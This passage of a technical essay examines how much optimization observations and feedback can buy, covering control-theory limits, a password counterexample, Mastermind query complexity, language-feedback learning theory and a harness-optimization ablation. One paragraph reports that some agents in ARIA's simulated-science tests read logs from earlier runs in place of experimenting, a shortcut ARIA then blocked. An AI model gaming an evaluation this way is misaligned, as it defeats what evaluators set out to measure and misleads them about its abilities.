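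Extra detail doesn't help if it is unrelated to the question. A 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with the lens cap on, titotal notes, records little more of value than a toy camera. The apple video has a less obvious form of the same problem. Newton's theory holds that all masses attract each other, but the pull between two apples half a metre apart is only a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple roughly ten billion times harder. Averaging over many videos might not remove the effect of the air, because two apples side by side can change the airflow in a way that draws them together.

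The video also fits many theories. The apple would fall in the same way if the camera were in an accelerating spaceship, if the ground pulled on everything with a constant force, or if objects had some unseen property like electric charge. Newton's explanation requires a gigantic mass out of view, and the frames show no sign of one. Physicists found evidence for general relativity over Newton's theory in a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit and in the bending of starlight near the sun, neither of which a webcam pointed at an apple would detect. titotal says that both pictures in the essay, one of an apple and one of grass, are computer graphics whose code included neither theory of gravity.

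When two theories predict the same frames, seeing those frames doesn't change the odds between them, however many pixels there are. The choice then depends entirely on what the reader believed beforehand. A defender of Yudkowsky could answer that the equations of general relativity are short, so a reader who favours simple theories would take them seriously from the start. That may be true, but then the reader gets the theory from mathematics and a preference for simplicity, and almost none of it from watching the apple. A theory that predicts pixels also has to describe the camera, the apple and the planet, and those descriptions might be much longer than the law of gravity.

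Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky's argument requires only that general relativity be among the hypotheses considered, while titotal asks whether the frames would make it likely, and acknowledges that the passage can be read in other ways. What matters for a loop is how much the frames themselves contribute, and titotal has the better argument on that question. Yudkowsky's broader point still holds, since people extract much less from their observations than an ideal reader could. The people in his story also use centuries of mathematics and physics to interpret their first grid, just as a language model uses what it learned in training to interpret its first log.

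According to titotal, observations have to be "fit for purpose". To measure the gravitational attraction between two balls in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a very sensitive balance, a 160-kilogram ball and an enclosure to keep out the wind. Likewise, programmers designed the stack trace for finding faults, so a short one can be more useful than hours of screen recording.

Prior knowledge helps less when the rules of the world are unfamiliar. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research-funding agency ARIA, describes tests of language models in five simulated worlds, each with about five hidden rules unlike those on Earth. The models had three to six simulated instruments and up to 24 hours to design and run experiments. In the chemistry world, GPT-5.5 found all five rules and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In a world about cause and effect, Gemini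 found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in the ecology, physics or genetics worlds.

These scores are generous because they use each model's best run out of three and don't count wrong rules against it. Still, they suggest models can learn some laws they couldn't have memorized, provided they can choose their own experiments. The test doesn't show how much familiar laws would have helped, since ARIA reports no comparison worlds that follow Earth's physics.

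In early runs, some agents found logs from previous attempts and tried to read them instead of working out the rules through new experiments. ARIA then blocked access to the logs to keep the runs independent. Such a log can contain more relevant information than any single instrument reading, but a count of the experiments in the current run would not include that information.

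## Does one bit of observation buy at most one bit of optimization?

*T* pass/fail marks can raise the chance of success by a factor of at most 2^*T*, so 10 marks give at most 10 bits of optimization. A theorem in control theory seems to set the same limit for every kind of observation, at one bit of optimization per relevant bit observed. But in a simple counterexample, 50 observed bits give about a million bits of optimization. Both results are correct because they measure optimization differently.

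### Steering a system with and without a sensor

Control theory is the study of how to make a system behave as intended. An open-loop controller acts without measuring the system, like a garden sprinkler on a timer, while a closed-loop controller measures it first, like a sprinkler with a soil moisture sensor.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, published in 2000, worked out how much the measurement can be worth. They judge a controller by how much entropy it removes from the system. Let *X* be the state of the system before the controller acts, *X′* the state afterwards, and *C* the action it takes. Their theorem is

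*H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)*

The left side is the entropy the closed-loop controller removes. *ΔH_open* is the most entropy any open-loop controller could remove with the same set of actions. *I(X; C)* is the mutual information between the state and the action, which is zero for a controller that doesn't observe the state.

Their example is a bit that starts as 0 or 1 with equal probability. The controller can leave it alone or flip it, an arrangement called a controlled-NOT gate. Without a sensor, the final bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whichever action the controller takes, so *ΔH_open* is zero. A controller that sees the bit can leave a 0 alone and flip a 1, so the bit always ends as 0. The controller gathers one bit of information and removes one bit of entropy, the most the theorem allows.

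Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), give the same controller a faulty sensor. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, the controller's choice carries 0.53 bits of information about the state. The final bit is then wrong one time in ten, so its entropy also falls by 0.53 bits. The controller can also remove less entropy than the information it gathers. If the bit starts as 1 nine times in ten, a controller that trusts the same sensor gathers 0.21 bits but removes no entropy, because the final bit is as uncertain as the original.

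A controller can sometimes reduce entropy without any information. If a third action always set the bit to 0, a controller could take that action without observing the bit and remove the whole bit of entropy, so *ΔH_open* would be 1.

The proof treats a controller with a sensor as a collection of controllers without one:

1. Take all the occasions on which the closed-loop controller chooses one particular action *c*, such as a flip. The sensor has already narrowed down the possible states on those occasions. From that point on, the controller does the same as an open-loop controller that always flips, applied to a system whose state is partly known.
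2. No open-loop controller can remove more than *ΔH_open*, so *H(X′ | c) ≥ H(X | c) − ΔH_open*.
3. The same holds for every action, so it holds on average: *H(X′ | C) ≥ H(X | C) − ΔH_open*.
4. Someone who doesn't know which action the controller took is, on average, at least as uncertain about the final state as someone who does. So *H(X′)* is at least *H(X′ | C)*, and therefore at least *H(X | C) − ΔH_open*.
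5. The entropy removed, *H(X) − H(X′)*, is then at most *H(X) − H(X | C) + ΔH_open*. The first two terms are the mutual information *I(X; C)*.

Step 2 works only if *ΔH_open* is the most that an open-loop controller could remove from any starting distribution of states, including ones the system never has in practice. The 2004 paper makes this explicit. *Proof Explained*, a walk-through of the theorem, shows why this matters, using a system whose state is one of the 32 strings of five binary digits. If the controller names the current string, the state becomes 00000. If it names a different string, the state jumps at random to one of the 31 strings other than 00000.

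Suppose this system starts in one of two strings, each equally likely. A controller that sees which one it is removes all of the uncertainty, which is 1 bit. A controller without a sensor can only guess, and half the time it scrambles the string, leaving a final entropy of about 3.5 bits, about 2.5 more than at the start. One observed bit therefore lowers the final entropy by about 3.5 bits compared with the best blind attempt on the same system. The theorem still holds, because a blind controller that started from a known string would add no entropy, so *ΔH_open* is zero. But a loop's blind success probability is measured on its actual task, and against that kind of baseline the theorem doesn't guarantee that one bit of observation yields at most one bit of optimization.

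The theorem also covers only one action, while a loop acts many times. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (Bania, 2019) calls the version for several steps "very weak". That version adds up the information each action reflects about the state at that moment, but leaves out the connection between the current action and earlier measurements, so it guarantees only that some strategy stays within the limit. Other strategies may exceed it. Touchette and Lloyd do give a limit for each step of a longer run, but it measures entropy for someone who knows all the controller's earlier actions. It doesn't directly limit how uncertain the final state is to someone who doesn't know them.

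Bania proves a more general result that replaces entropy with any cost that depends on the final state. Compared with the best open-loop controller, the expected cost falls by at most some function of the mutual information between the system's whole history and the controller's actions. This function is zero when there is no information and never decreases as information grows. Under further conditions, the reduction is at most a constant times the information, but the constant depends on the problem. For example, one bit about which of two valves is open might save a litre of water in one factory and prevent the loss of the whole building in another.

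### A password worth a million bits

John Wentworth, a researcher who writes on the discussion site LessWrong, conjectured that observing *N* more bits lets a system perform at most *N* more bits of optimization. He defined optimization as control over the outcome. In his setup, the system is given a long random string of bits as its goal and chooses its action based on that goal. The number of bits of optimization is the mutual information between the goal and the outcome when the system chooses its action in the best possible way. This is how much someone who saw only the outcome could learn about the goal. A person with a working light switch has one bit of control over the lamp, because anyone who sees the lamp can tell whether she wanted it on or off.

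This is also how engineers measure the capacity of a communication line. The goal is the message, the action is the signal, and the observation is some information about the noise on the line that only the sender gets. *On Error Exponents of Encoder-Assisted Communication Systems* (2020) studies a close relative of this problem, in which a helper sees the noise and can describe it to the sender, but only at a limited rate.

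Wentworth's first example supports the conjecture. It involves a one-bit action, a hidden bit that the system may or may not observe, and a one-bit outcome. The outcome is the XOR of the action and the hidden bit, so it is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. If the system can't see the hidden bit, it has no control, because the outcome is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever it does. If it can see the hidden bit, it can choose the outcome. One observed bit therefore gives one bit of optimization, as with the controlled-NOT gate.

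One bit of observation can buy far more than one bit of optimization. Suppose the action is a string of 1,000 bits, and the outcome is a copy of that string if its last bit matches a hidden bit, and all zeros otherwise. A system that can't see the hidden bit matches it half the time, so it controls about 500 bits of the outcome on average. A system that can see the hidden bit always matches it and can set the other 999 bits freely, so observing one bit adds about 500 bits of control.

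The counterexample that settled the question uses a random 50-bit password and a channel that can carry a million bits. The action consists of a million-bit message and a guess at the password. If the guess is right, the outcome is the message, and if it is wrong, the outcome is 0. A system that doesn't know the password guesses it with probability 2^-50, so on average it controls about a billionth of a bit of the outcome. A system that has observed the password controls all million bits, although the conjecture would have limited its gain to 50.

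The example may look like a trick, because somebody had to build the channel and the lock first. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) addresses this objection by modelling the world as a single long tape of bits that changes according to fixed, reversible rules. dr s finds no limit on how much optimization one observed bit can unlock, but only in worlds whose rules already contain something like a lock. For example, a bank password lets someone move a fortune because the bank, the account and the money already exist.

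The system also has to know the rules. In dr s's model, a simple lock compares two bits and, if they match, swaps one stretch of tape with another. Swapping each pair of bits takes an instruction that names four positions on the tape. On a tape of two million bits, each position takes 21 bits to write, so swapping a million-bit stretch takes about 84 million bits of instructions, far more than the optimization they make possible. But the instructions are repetitive, so they can be written as a loop in about 104 bits. Laws of nature are regular too, which is why a short description of them can be so useful. If the system doesn't know some of the rules, those rules gradually scramble the parts of the tape it was relying on.

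Similarly, in debugging, ten bits can locate the one faulty line in a 1,024-line program. Fixing that line can turn a useless program into a working one, because the other 1,023 lines are already right.

### Three ways to value the same key

Touchette and Lloyd's theorem and the password example can both be right because reducing the outcome's entropy is different from controlling the outcome. Suppose the system's goal is to send one particular message. Without the password, the outcome is almost certainly 0, so its entropy is close to zero. With the password, the outcome is certainly the message, so its entropy is zero. By this measure the password makes almost no difference, since it replaces a predictable failure with a predictable success. Likewise, a loop that always submits an empty program has a perfectly predictable result.

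The report's own measure, bits of optimization towards a stated target, gives a third value of 50 bits. This is because the password raises the chance of delivering the chosen message from 2^-50 to 1.

| What is measured, compared with the best blind attempt | XOR example (1 bit observed) | Password example (50 bits observed) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy removed from the outcome | 1 | about 0 |
| Control over the outcome (Wentworth's definition) | 1 | about 1,000,000 |
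| Rise in the probability of one chosen outcome, as a base-2 logarithm | 1 | 50 |

The three measures agree on the XOR example, which helps explain why the conjecture seemed plausible. For a loop, the last measure is usually the most relevant, because people run a loop to hit a particular target. A predictable result is no use to them if it misses that target, and they seldom need a generator that could produce any of a huge number of outcomes on request.

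A fourth measure starts from a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* cites Wentworth's result that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to minimizing the average length of the outcome's description, in a code that gives better outcomes shorter descriptions. This measure is also in bits, but doubling all the utilities doubles the number of bits gained without changing which outcomes are better, so it can't have a fixed ratio to observed bits either.

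### A limit on the chance of success

For a loop with a fixed target, mutual information limits the chance of success. Let *X* be the facts that determine which candidates meet the target, *Y* everything the loop receives from all its trials, and *I* the mutual information between *X* and *Y*. Let *q* be the blind success probability (written *b* in the argument about pass/fail marks), and *p* the loop's actual chance of success.

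1. Imagine running the loop in many worlds where the facts differ, then shuffling the final candidates so that each world gets one from an unrelated run. A shuffled candidate reflects nothing about its new world, so it succeeds with probability at most *q*.
2. Suppose someone sees a world together with a candidate and wants to know whether the pair is original or shuffled. The evidence in a pair is the base-2 logarithm of how much more probable it is among the originals than among the shuffled pairs. Averaged over original pairs, this equals the mutual information between world and candidate. It can't exceed *I*, since the candidate depends on the world only through *Y*.
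3. Knowing only whether the candidate succeeded gives no more evidence, on average, than seeing the whole pair. If shuffled candidates succeed with probability exactly *q*, this means

   *p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ I*

4. The left side equals *p* log₂(1/*q*), minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *p*, plus a term that is never negative. The coin's entropy is at most 1 bit, so *p* log₂(1/*q*) − 1 ≤ *I*. If shuffled candidates succeed less often than *q*, this still holds.

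Rearranging gives

*P(success) ≤ (I + 1) / log₂(1/q)*

For a target with a blind success probability of 2^-40, the denominator is 40, so near-certain success takes about 40 relevant bits. The more exact formula in step 3 shows that a 90% chance of success takes at least 35.5 bits. This limit applies to loops of any length, because *Y* includes the whole record and therefore everything the generator could retain from it.

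The formula doesn't include the number of trials. The 40 bits might come from 40 tests that each halve the possibilities, from four stack traces that each locate a different fault among 1,024 lines, or from a single readout. They might also take about a trillion trials, if each trial reports only whether a candidate met the target and nearly all fail.

The formula also fits the password example. The target is to deliver one particular message, so *q* is 2^-50. The whole password provides 50 relevant bits, and the formula then allows a success probability of 1. The message's length doesn't matter, so opening a lock that guarded a ten-bit message would also take 50 bits. A system that had no information about how the lock worked would have a much smaller *q*, and would need extra bits to find out. The blind success probability, *q*, therefore already accounts for dr s's point about knowing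 the rules.

In *Learners that Use Little Information*, Bassily, Moran and colleagues (2017) use a bound of the same form to study overfitting, where a learning algorithm does better on its training examples than on new ones. If the algorithm's output carries at most *d* bits about its *m* training examples, the probability that its error rate on them differs from its true error rate by more than *ε* is below (*d* + 1)/(2*mε*² − 1). With 1,000 examples and one bit, the chance of a gap of more than 10 percentage points is below 11%.

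*The Famine of Forte* (2016) gives a similar bound for search problems. It limits the expected probability of success using the mutual information between the target and the information the search algorithm receives. The bound treats the target's size relative to the search space and the predictability of its location as separate factors, whereas *q* combines them. *Decomposable Probability-of-Success Metrics in Algorithmic Search* (2020) extends the result to a wider family of success measures.

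### Average bits and guaranteed bits

Twenty pass/fail marks can carry 20 bits of mutual information, and for a target with *q* = 2^-40 the formula then allows a success probability of up to 52.5%. Counting the possible results gives a limit of about one in a million for the same marks. Both limits are valid, so the lower one applies. The formula's limit is much higher because mutual information is an average.

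Suppose a single log reveals the complete answer half the time and is useless otherwise. It carries 20 bits on average, and the loop succeeds about half the time, close to the formula's limit. Twenty pass/fail marks can't do this because no set of 20 marks can single out one possibility in a trillion. In the password example, someone who always learns the first 25 of the 50 digits has only a one-in-34-million chance of guessing the rest. Someone who learns all 50 digits half the time and none otherwise also gets 25 bits on average, but opens the lock half the time.

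The effect is larger still for rare but complete answers. If a log contains the whole 40-bit answer only one time in 40, it provides just 1 bit of information on average, but it raises the chance of success from 2^-40 to about 1 in 40, which is almost 35 bits of optimization. So one bit of mutual information can produce far more than one bit of optimization, even when the target is fixed and the baseline is the best blind choice. Going from 1 in 40 to near certainty adds only about 5 more bits of optimization, but it takes about 39 more bits of information.

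Bassily and colleagues show that a more careful proof would not remove this weakness. They construct a learning problem and an algorithm whose output carries only a small, fixed number of bits about its *m* training examples, however large *m* is. With probability at least 1/*m*, the algorithm still produces a rule that is wrong on at least half of new cases.

Max-information, a stricter measure based on the most revealing case instead of the average, restores the one-for-one rate. If no record can make any set of facts more than 2^*k* times as probable as before, the loop's chance of success is at most 2^*k* × *q*, just as with *k* pass/fail marks. A designer can guarantee such a limit by allowing only a few possible results. Guaranteeing it for full logs is much harder, because the designer would have to rule out that one log in 40 contains the whole answer.

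## In theory, how many trials can richer feedback save?

A lock with ten decimal digits has ten billion possible codes. Suppose every code is equally likely and each attempt to open the lock counts as one trial. The number of trials needed to find the code depends on what a failed attempt reveals.

If the lock just stays shut, each failed attempt rules out only one code. The best strategy is to avoid repeats, and the right code is then equally likely to come up at any point in the search. Finding it takes an average of (10^10 + 1)/2 tries, or about five billion. At one try per second, that is about 158 years.

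If the lock also marks each digit right or wrong, ten tries are enough. The first try is ten zeros, and the marks show which of them are right. The second try keeps those and puts a 1 in all the remaining positions, the third does the same with a 2, and so on. Any position still unsolved on the tenth try must hold a 9. This method takes 9.5 tries on average.

Now suppose the lock keeps a failure record that lists the entered code next to the correct one. Anyone who reads it can open the lock on the second try.

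Identifying the code takes 33.2 bits. Ten right-or-wrong marks can carry up to 10 bits, so by that maximum, four sets might have been enough. It takes ten tries in the worst case because each digit of the first guess has only a one in ten chance of being right, so most of the marks are "wrong" and the first set carries only 4.7 bits on average.

### Query complexity and Mastermind

Query complexity is the study of how many tests the best possible search method needs. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) uses a version for optimization called black-box complexity, the smallest average number of tests that any method can guarantee on every problem in a given class. For *n* on/off switches with a single correct setting and no hints, this number is 2^(*n*−1) + 0.5, so each extra switch roughly doubles it. Evolutionary algorithms and hill climbers can't beat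 this figure, nor can a language model with no other information about the setting. Given a list of 2,000 phone numbers that includes the ten-digit lock's code, a generator needs only about 1,000 tries on average.

In the board game Mastermind, one player hides a row of coloured pegs and the other tries to guess it. After each guess, the first player says how many pegs are the right colour in the right place, and how many others are the right colour in the wrong place. The commercial version has four positions and six colours, so there are 1,296 possible codes. A player told only "right" or "wrong" would need 648.5 guesses on average. With both counts, five guesses are always enough, as Donald Knuth showed (cited in Martinsson and Su, 2020, *Mastermind with a Linear Number of Queries*).

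A ten-digit lock that showed only how many digits were right would be a game of Mastermind with ten positions and ten colours. Each try has 11 possible results. *Optimal schemes for combinatorial query problems with integer feedback* (2022) gives the resulting lower bound on the number of tries, *n* log *k* / log(*n* + 1) for *n* positions and *k* colours, or 9.6 here. A formula that Martinsson and Su quote from earlier work guarantees a solution within 41 tries. So merging the ten marks into one total adds at most 31 tries to the worst case, while reducing that total to "open" or "shut" adds billions of tries. A loop that receives a single number can still learn quickly if that number rises with each part of the design that is right.

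The count could carry up to 3.5 bits, but a first guess usually gets no more than two digits right, so its count carries only about 1.8. Martinsson and Su compare this to a bootstrapping paradox, because the player has to use early guesses to learn how to make later ones more informative. They proved that when there are as many colours as positions, the number of guesses only has to grow in proportion to the number of positions, *n*, which closed a gap that had been open for almost 40 years. A player who has to write down every guess in advance needs on the order of *n* log *n*. A laboratory that orders all its tests before it sees any results similarly can't use early results to choose later tests.

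The growth rates for different kinds of answer are:

| What each guess returns | How the number of guesses grows |
|---|---|
| Whether the whole code is right | *k*^*n* |
| Number of right positions, two colours | *n* / log *n* |
| Number of right positions, *k* colours | *n* log *k* / log *n* + *k* |
| The same, plus right colours in wrong places | *n* log *k* / log *n* + *k*/*n* |
| Whether any position is right (*k* = *n*, no repeated colours) | *n* log *n* |

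In the two-colour game, a long code takes fewer guesses to find than it has positions. *The Query Complexity of a Permutation-Based Variant of Mastermind* (2018) traces this game to Erdős and Rényi.

The last row comes from *The Exact Query Complexity of Yes-No Permutation Mastermind* (El Ouali and Sauerland, 2020). Suppose the lock's ten digits are all different, which leaves 3,628,800 codes. If each try reveals only whether at least one digit is in the right place, the paper's bounds on the number of tries are 22 and 43. If each try reveals only whether the lock opened, the average is 1.8 million tries. Both answers are a single yes or no, but about 63% of first guesses have at least one digit in the right place, so the first kind of answer carries 0.95 bits.

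Query complexity measures the number of tests, not the work of choosing them. Martinsson and Su note that deciding whether a set of Mastermind answers fits any code is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every long code. A learner may therefore have all the information it needs and still be unable to use it. Forgetting earlier results also raises the number of tests needed. *The Query Complexity of a Permutation-Based Variant of Mastermind* reports a lower bound on the order of *n*² tests for methods that remember just one earlier guess and learn nothing from guesses worse than their best. An optimization loop that keeps its best design and discards the records of its failures works in much the same way.

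### Learning from feedback in words

Counting the possible answers isn't much use for explanations in words or for logs. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) instead looks at which hypotheses the feedback rules out. In its setting, a learner repeatedly picks an action from a finite list and receives text in return. Each action also earns a reward between 0 and 1, which the learner never sees. The learner's regret is the total reward it loses by not choosing the best action every time.

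A hypothesis is a text that describes the problem fully enough to determine the reward and the feedback for every action. For the lock, one hypothesis might be "the code is 4071986325, and the display marks each digit". A verifier takes an action, the feedback and a hypothesis, and returns a penalty between 0 and 1. A penalty of zero means the feedback doesn't contradict the hypothesis, though the hypothesis may still be false. If a guess of ten zeros gets a "right" mark in the second position, the verifier penalizes every hypothesis whose code has a different digit there.

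Their measure of difficulty is the transfer eluder dimension. Roughly, it is the largest number of trials in a row that could each still bring a surprise about the reward. Take a list of actions that the learner has already tried. Another action is new if two hypotheses both fit the feedback on the whole list but predict different rewards for that action. The dimension, *d*, is the length of the longest list in which every action was new when the learner reached it. In symbols, with a tolerance *ε*, action *a* is new if some pair of hypotheses *η* and *η′* satisfies

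*Σ_i [L(a_i; η, η′) − L_min(a_i; η′)] ≤ ε²  and  |r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| > ε*

Here *L(a_i; η, η′)* is the average penalty for *η* on the feedback that action *a_i* would produce if *η′* were true, *L_min* is the lowest average penalty that any hypothesis gets on that feedback, and *r* is the predicted reward. The older eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, uses rewards in both conditions. The transfer version uses feedback in the condition that tests hypotheses and keeps rewards in the other.

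Their main example is a hidden solution with *L* reasoning steps and *S* options per step, where the reward is 1 only if every step is right. With ten steps and ten options, this is the ten-digit lock. The table gives their upper bound on *d*, ignoring constant factors, and the number of tries a simple digit-by-digit search would take.

| What a failed try reveals | Bound on *d* | *d* for the lock | Average tries | Most tries |
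|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that it failed | *S*^*L* | 10 billion | 5 billion | 10 billion |
| The position of the first wrong digit | *S* × *L* | 100 | 46 | 91 |
| That position and the correct digit | *L* | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| The whole code | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

An eleventh digit would multiply the first bound by ten but add only ten to the second and one to the third. In this sense, feedback can be exponentially better than reward. In another of the paper's examples, each symbol is a 0 or a 1, and the feedback marks every symbol as right or wrong. One try then reveals the whole string, because a wrong 0 must be a 1. The dimension is 1, while learning from reward alone takes on the order of 2^*L* tries.

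The paper's algorithm, HELiX, keeps every hypothesis that still fits the feedback reasonably well. If they all agree on a best action, it takes that action. Otherwise it acts on the hypothesis that promises the highest reward. Its regret after *T* trials is at most

*Õ(T^(3/4) × (log N)^(1/4) × √d)*

where *N* is the number of meaningfully different hypotheses and *Õ* hides constants and logarithmic factors. The average regret per trial therefore falls towards zero, but slowly. Halving this limit takes about 16 times as many trials, or four times as many if the verifier's penalty is a squared prediction error.

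The guarantee is useful for comparing kinds of feedback, but it is a very loose forecast of how many trials are needed. With the constants from the proof, it still allows failure on all of the first 15,000 or so trials of the lock that reveals its code, although that lock takes only two trials.

Xu, Nie and colleagues also prove that detailed feedback is no harder to learn from than reward, as long as the verifier can use the feedback to distinguish any two hypotheses that predict different rewards. This result resembles the data processing inequality, but it concerns the difficulty of learning rather than the number of bits.

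### Naming the mistake, or only contradicting the guess

Feedback in words can help far less if it only shows that a guess is wrong. In *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, Li, Jiang and Li (2026) consider a user with *K* hidden requirements from a list of *H* possible ones. Their program adds one requirement at a time and tests it by making proposals that satisfy it. If the feedback can only contradict the requirements under test, the number of tests grows roughly with *H*. If it also names a missing requirement with probability *p*, that number falls to roughly *K*/*p*.

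They checked this on a Mastermind game with three positions, where a requirement is one colour in one position. With three colours, the program tested 9 requirements on average when the feedback didn't name any and 4 when it did. With 20 colours, it tested 51 and solved the game in 74% of runs without names, compared with 18 and 99% with them. The formula *K*/*p* doesn't contain the number of colours, so it doesn't account for the rise from 4 tests to 18. The feedback may have named requirements less often as colours were added, which would lower *p*.

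Sometimes a total is nearly as good as the details. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) compare a learner that sees a reward after every step with one that sees only the sum at the end. On the lock, the first would see ten marks and the second only a count. They find that the numbers of attempts the two learners need differ by at most a factor of about the number of steps if the problem has low coverability, meaning that one fixed mix of experience includes a fair share of every situation that any strategy could reach.

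The result of trying a combination, that the lock opens or stays shut, isn't a sum of marks for separate digits. It could be treated as a reward for the last digit, but then the situation has to include the other nine digits, which raises the coverability figure to ten billion.

Chen and colleagues also construct two-step problems in which the sum of the two rewards provides almost no information. If *m* numbers describe the reward, a learner that sees both rewards needs on the order of *m*² attempts to reach a given accuracy, while one that sees only the sum needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with *m*.

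Rare success causes a similar problem when training a model's weights. According to *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), a model that succeeds with small probability *ε* may need on the order of 1/*ε* attempts to estimate even one component of the update from reward alone. Text feedback provides a signal even when an attempt fails.

### When the feedback is noisy, false or irrelevant

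The language-feedback guarantee assumes that one of the learner's hypotheses is true and that the learner can work out how good any action would be under each hypothesis. It also assumes that the learner interprets feedback accurately enough on average that no false hypothesis gets a lower average penalty than the true one.

Suppose the lock displays its marks from right to left, but the learner reads them from left to right. After trying each digit in all ten positions, the learner enters the code backwards, and the lock stays shut. If the learner's hypotheses include a reversed display, one more try opens the lock. Otherwise, no hypothesis fits, and more marks from the same display won't help.

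Xu, Nie and colleagues work out how smaller errors affect the guarantee. If the true hypothesis can get an average penalty up to *Δ* above the lowest, the bound on average regret levels off at a floor on the order of √*Δ* instead of falling to zero. Making the verifier 100 times more accurate therefore lowers that floor only tenfold. An error in judging how good actions are also adds a fixed loss to every trial. The learner may still improve quickly at first, but it is no longer guaranteed to reach the best action.

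Random noise does much less damage. Suppose each digit mark is wrong one time in ten, independently of the others. The learner can enter each of the ten codes made of a single repeated digit nine times, then take a majority vote on every mark. After these 90 tries, all 100 votes are correct with a probability of about 91%, so the next try will usually open the lock. The total of 91 tries is about nine times as many as with perfect marks, but far fewer than five billion.

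Noise matters more when the target is a point on a continuous scale. Raginsky and Rakhlin give the example of a curve of known shape whose lowest point could be anywhere between 0 and 1. One exact reading of the curve's height and slope reveals the lowest point. If readings contain random noise with variance *σ*², the number of readings needed to get within *ε* of the minimum value is on the order of *σ*²/*ε*, which grows without limit as *ε* shrinks.

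Their theory also excludes feedback like the record that lists the correct code. It usually requires "local" answers, which depend only on how the function behaves near the tested point, and they say most sources of feedback in practice are local. A crash log is often local, since it describes the run that failed. It helps with a very different design only if the reader knows how that design relates to the one that failed.

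False feedback is worse than random noise because repeating the test doesn't expose it. If the display always marks one wrong digit as right, the learner ends up with one error in an unknown position. Checking nine alternatives in each of ten positions takes up to 90 more tries. If five wrong digits are marked right, there are about 15 million codes to check. A learner that treats every mark as certain never opens the lock in either case.

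To test how much it helps to check claims first, Li and colleagues used a film-recommendation task and replaced half of the requirements named in the feedback with false ones. The success rate fell from 90% to 60% for their program, which tests a requirement before adopting it, and from 23% to 8% for the best alternative that adopted requirements immediately.

The checking has to be reliable. In a version that didn't use names, the share of runs that found an acceptable list fell from 57% to 21% when they replaced the rule-based check with a language model. The *K*/*p* guarantee also assumes that feedback never names a false requirement and that every false requirement on the list would exclude all the best answers. If someone wants a 1990s comedy and wouldn't mind a short one, the extra requirement "under two hours" still allows some of the best answers, so the guarantee no longer applies.

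Richer feedback can still save some trials when an adversary chooses the problem, provided the feedback is true. *Learning to Bid Without Knowing your Value* (2017) studies a bidder in repeated auctions, where an adversary can change the bidder's values and the auction rules from one auction to the next. After each auction, the bidder learns what every possible bid would have earned under the outcome that occurred, and how likely each bid was to produce that outcome. With *B* possible bids and *O* outcomes, the bidder's regret after *T* auctions is at most 2√(2*T* × *O* × log *B*). Going from a thousand possible bids to a million raises this limit by only about 41%.

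Feedback that has nothing to do with the next choice, like the log full of timestamps, saves no trials. In the theory of Xu, Nie and colleagues, random text gives an infinite transfer eluder dimension. But the dimension can also be infinite in an easy problem, such as one where the feedback names the best action without showing how good any action is. HELiX would choose that action at once, because it is best under every remaining hypothesis. The dimension is therefore not a lower bound on the number of trials. Xu, Nie and colleagues add that nobody can estimate it directly when the learner is a language model, so the theory can't predict how many trials a particular model would save.

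## Do language models need fewer trials when they read logs as well as scores?

Researchers can test this directly on software tasks by changing the feedback while keeping the trials the same. In these tests, strong models improved much more from the same number of trials when they could read the logs as well as the scores. Models that are worse at interpreting logs gain less. In one experiment, a small model that read its error messages needed as many attempts as one that kept guessing without them.

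### Forty harnesses, with and without traces

A language model's harness is the code around it that decides what information to store, look up and show to the model. In a customer-service program, for example, the harness might decide which old messages the model sees before it replies. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, built a system that improves harnesses automatically while the model's weights stay fixed:

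1. A coding agent, which is a language model that can run commands and edit files, looks through a folder. The folder holds the source code, scores and execution traces of every harness tested so far.
2. The agent works out what probably went wrong and writes one or more new harnesses.
3. The system tests each new harness on a set of tasks, and saves its code, score and traces in the folder.
4. The agent starts again with the larger folder.

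The agent was Claude Code running the model Claude Opus 4.6. The folder was usually far too large for it to read at once, so it searched with ordinary commands, such as one that finds every line containing a certain word. In the most demanding setting, it opened a median of 82 files per round. Testing a single harness could produce up to 10 million tokens of records (a token is a word or part of a word). Lee and colleagues estimate that earlier methods for improving text worked with 100 to 30,000 tokens per step.

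To find out which records mattered, they ran an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system and measures the effect. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, predicted criminal charges from case descriptions, diseases from symptoms, and the starting materials of a chemical reaction from its product. The harness selected what to store from a series of labelled examples and what to show the model for each new case. A search ran for 20 rounds with two new harnesses in each, for a total of 40 trials.

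| What the agent could read | Median accuracy (%) | Best accuracy (%) | Harnesses that beat showing no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the starting harness (independent attempts) | 34.0 | 44.2 | not reported |
| Earlier code and scores | 34.6 | 41.3 | 26 |
| Earlier code, scores and written summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 | 23 |
| Earlier code, scores and full traces | 50.0 | 56.7 | 39 |

The median harness the agent wrote with full traces was better than the best one from any other row. When the agent saw only scores, its median harness was hardly better than one written without feedback. Forty accuracy figures can carry well over 40 bits, but the agent couldn't use that information to design better harnesses.

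Lee and colleagues also compared their system with other automatic optimizers, using the same proposing model and the same number of trials. They say their system matched the next-best optimizer's accuracy after 60 trials in only four, and elsewhere they put the reduction at tenfold. The other optimizers differ from theirs in more than feedback, so the ablation is better evidence about the effect of traces. But the ablation compares accuracy after equal numbers of trials, so it doesn't measure how many fewer trials are needed with traces.

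The ablation gives one set of figures for each condition and doesn't show how much they would vary if the search were repeated. The 40 harnesses from one search aren't independent, because later ones build on earlier ones. The 15-point gap in the median is probably too large to be due to chance, but the gap between 41.3 and 38.7 could easily be.

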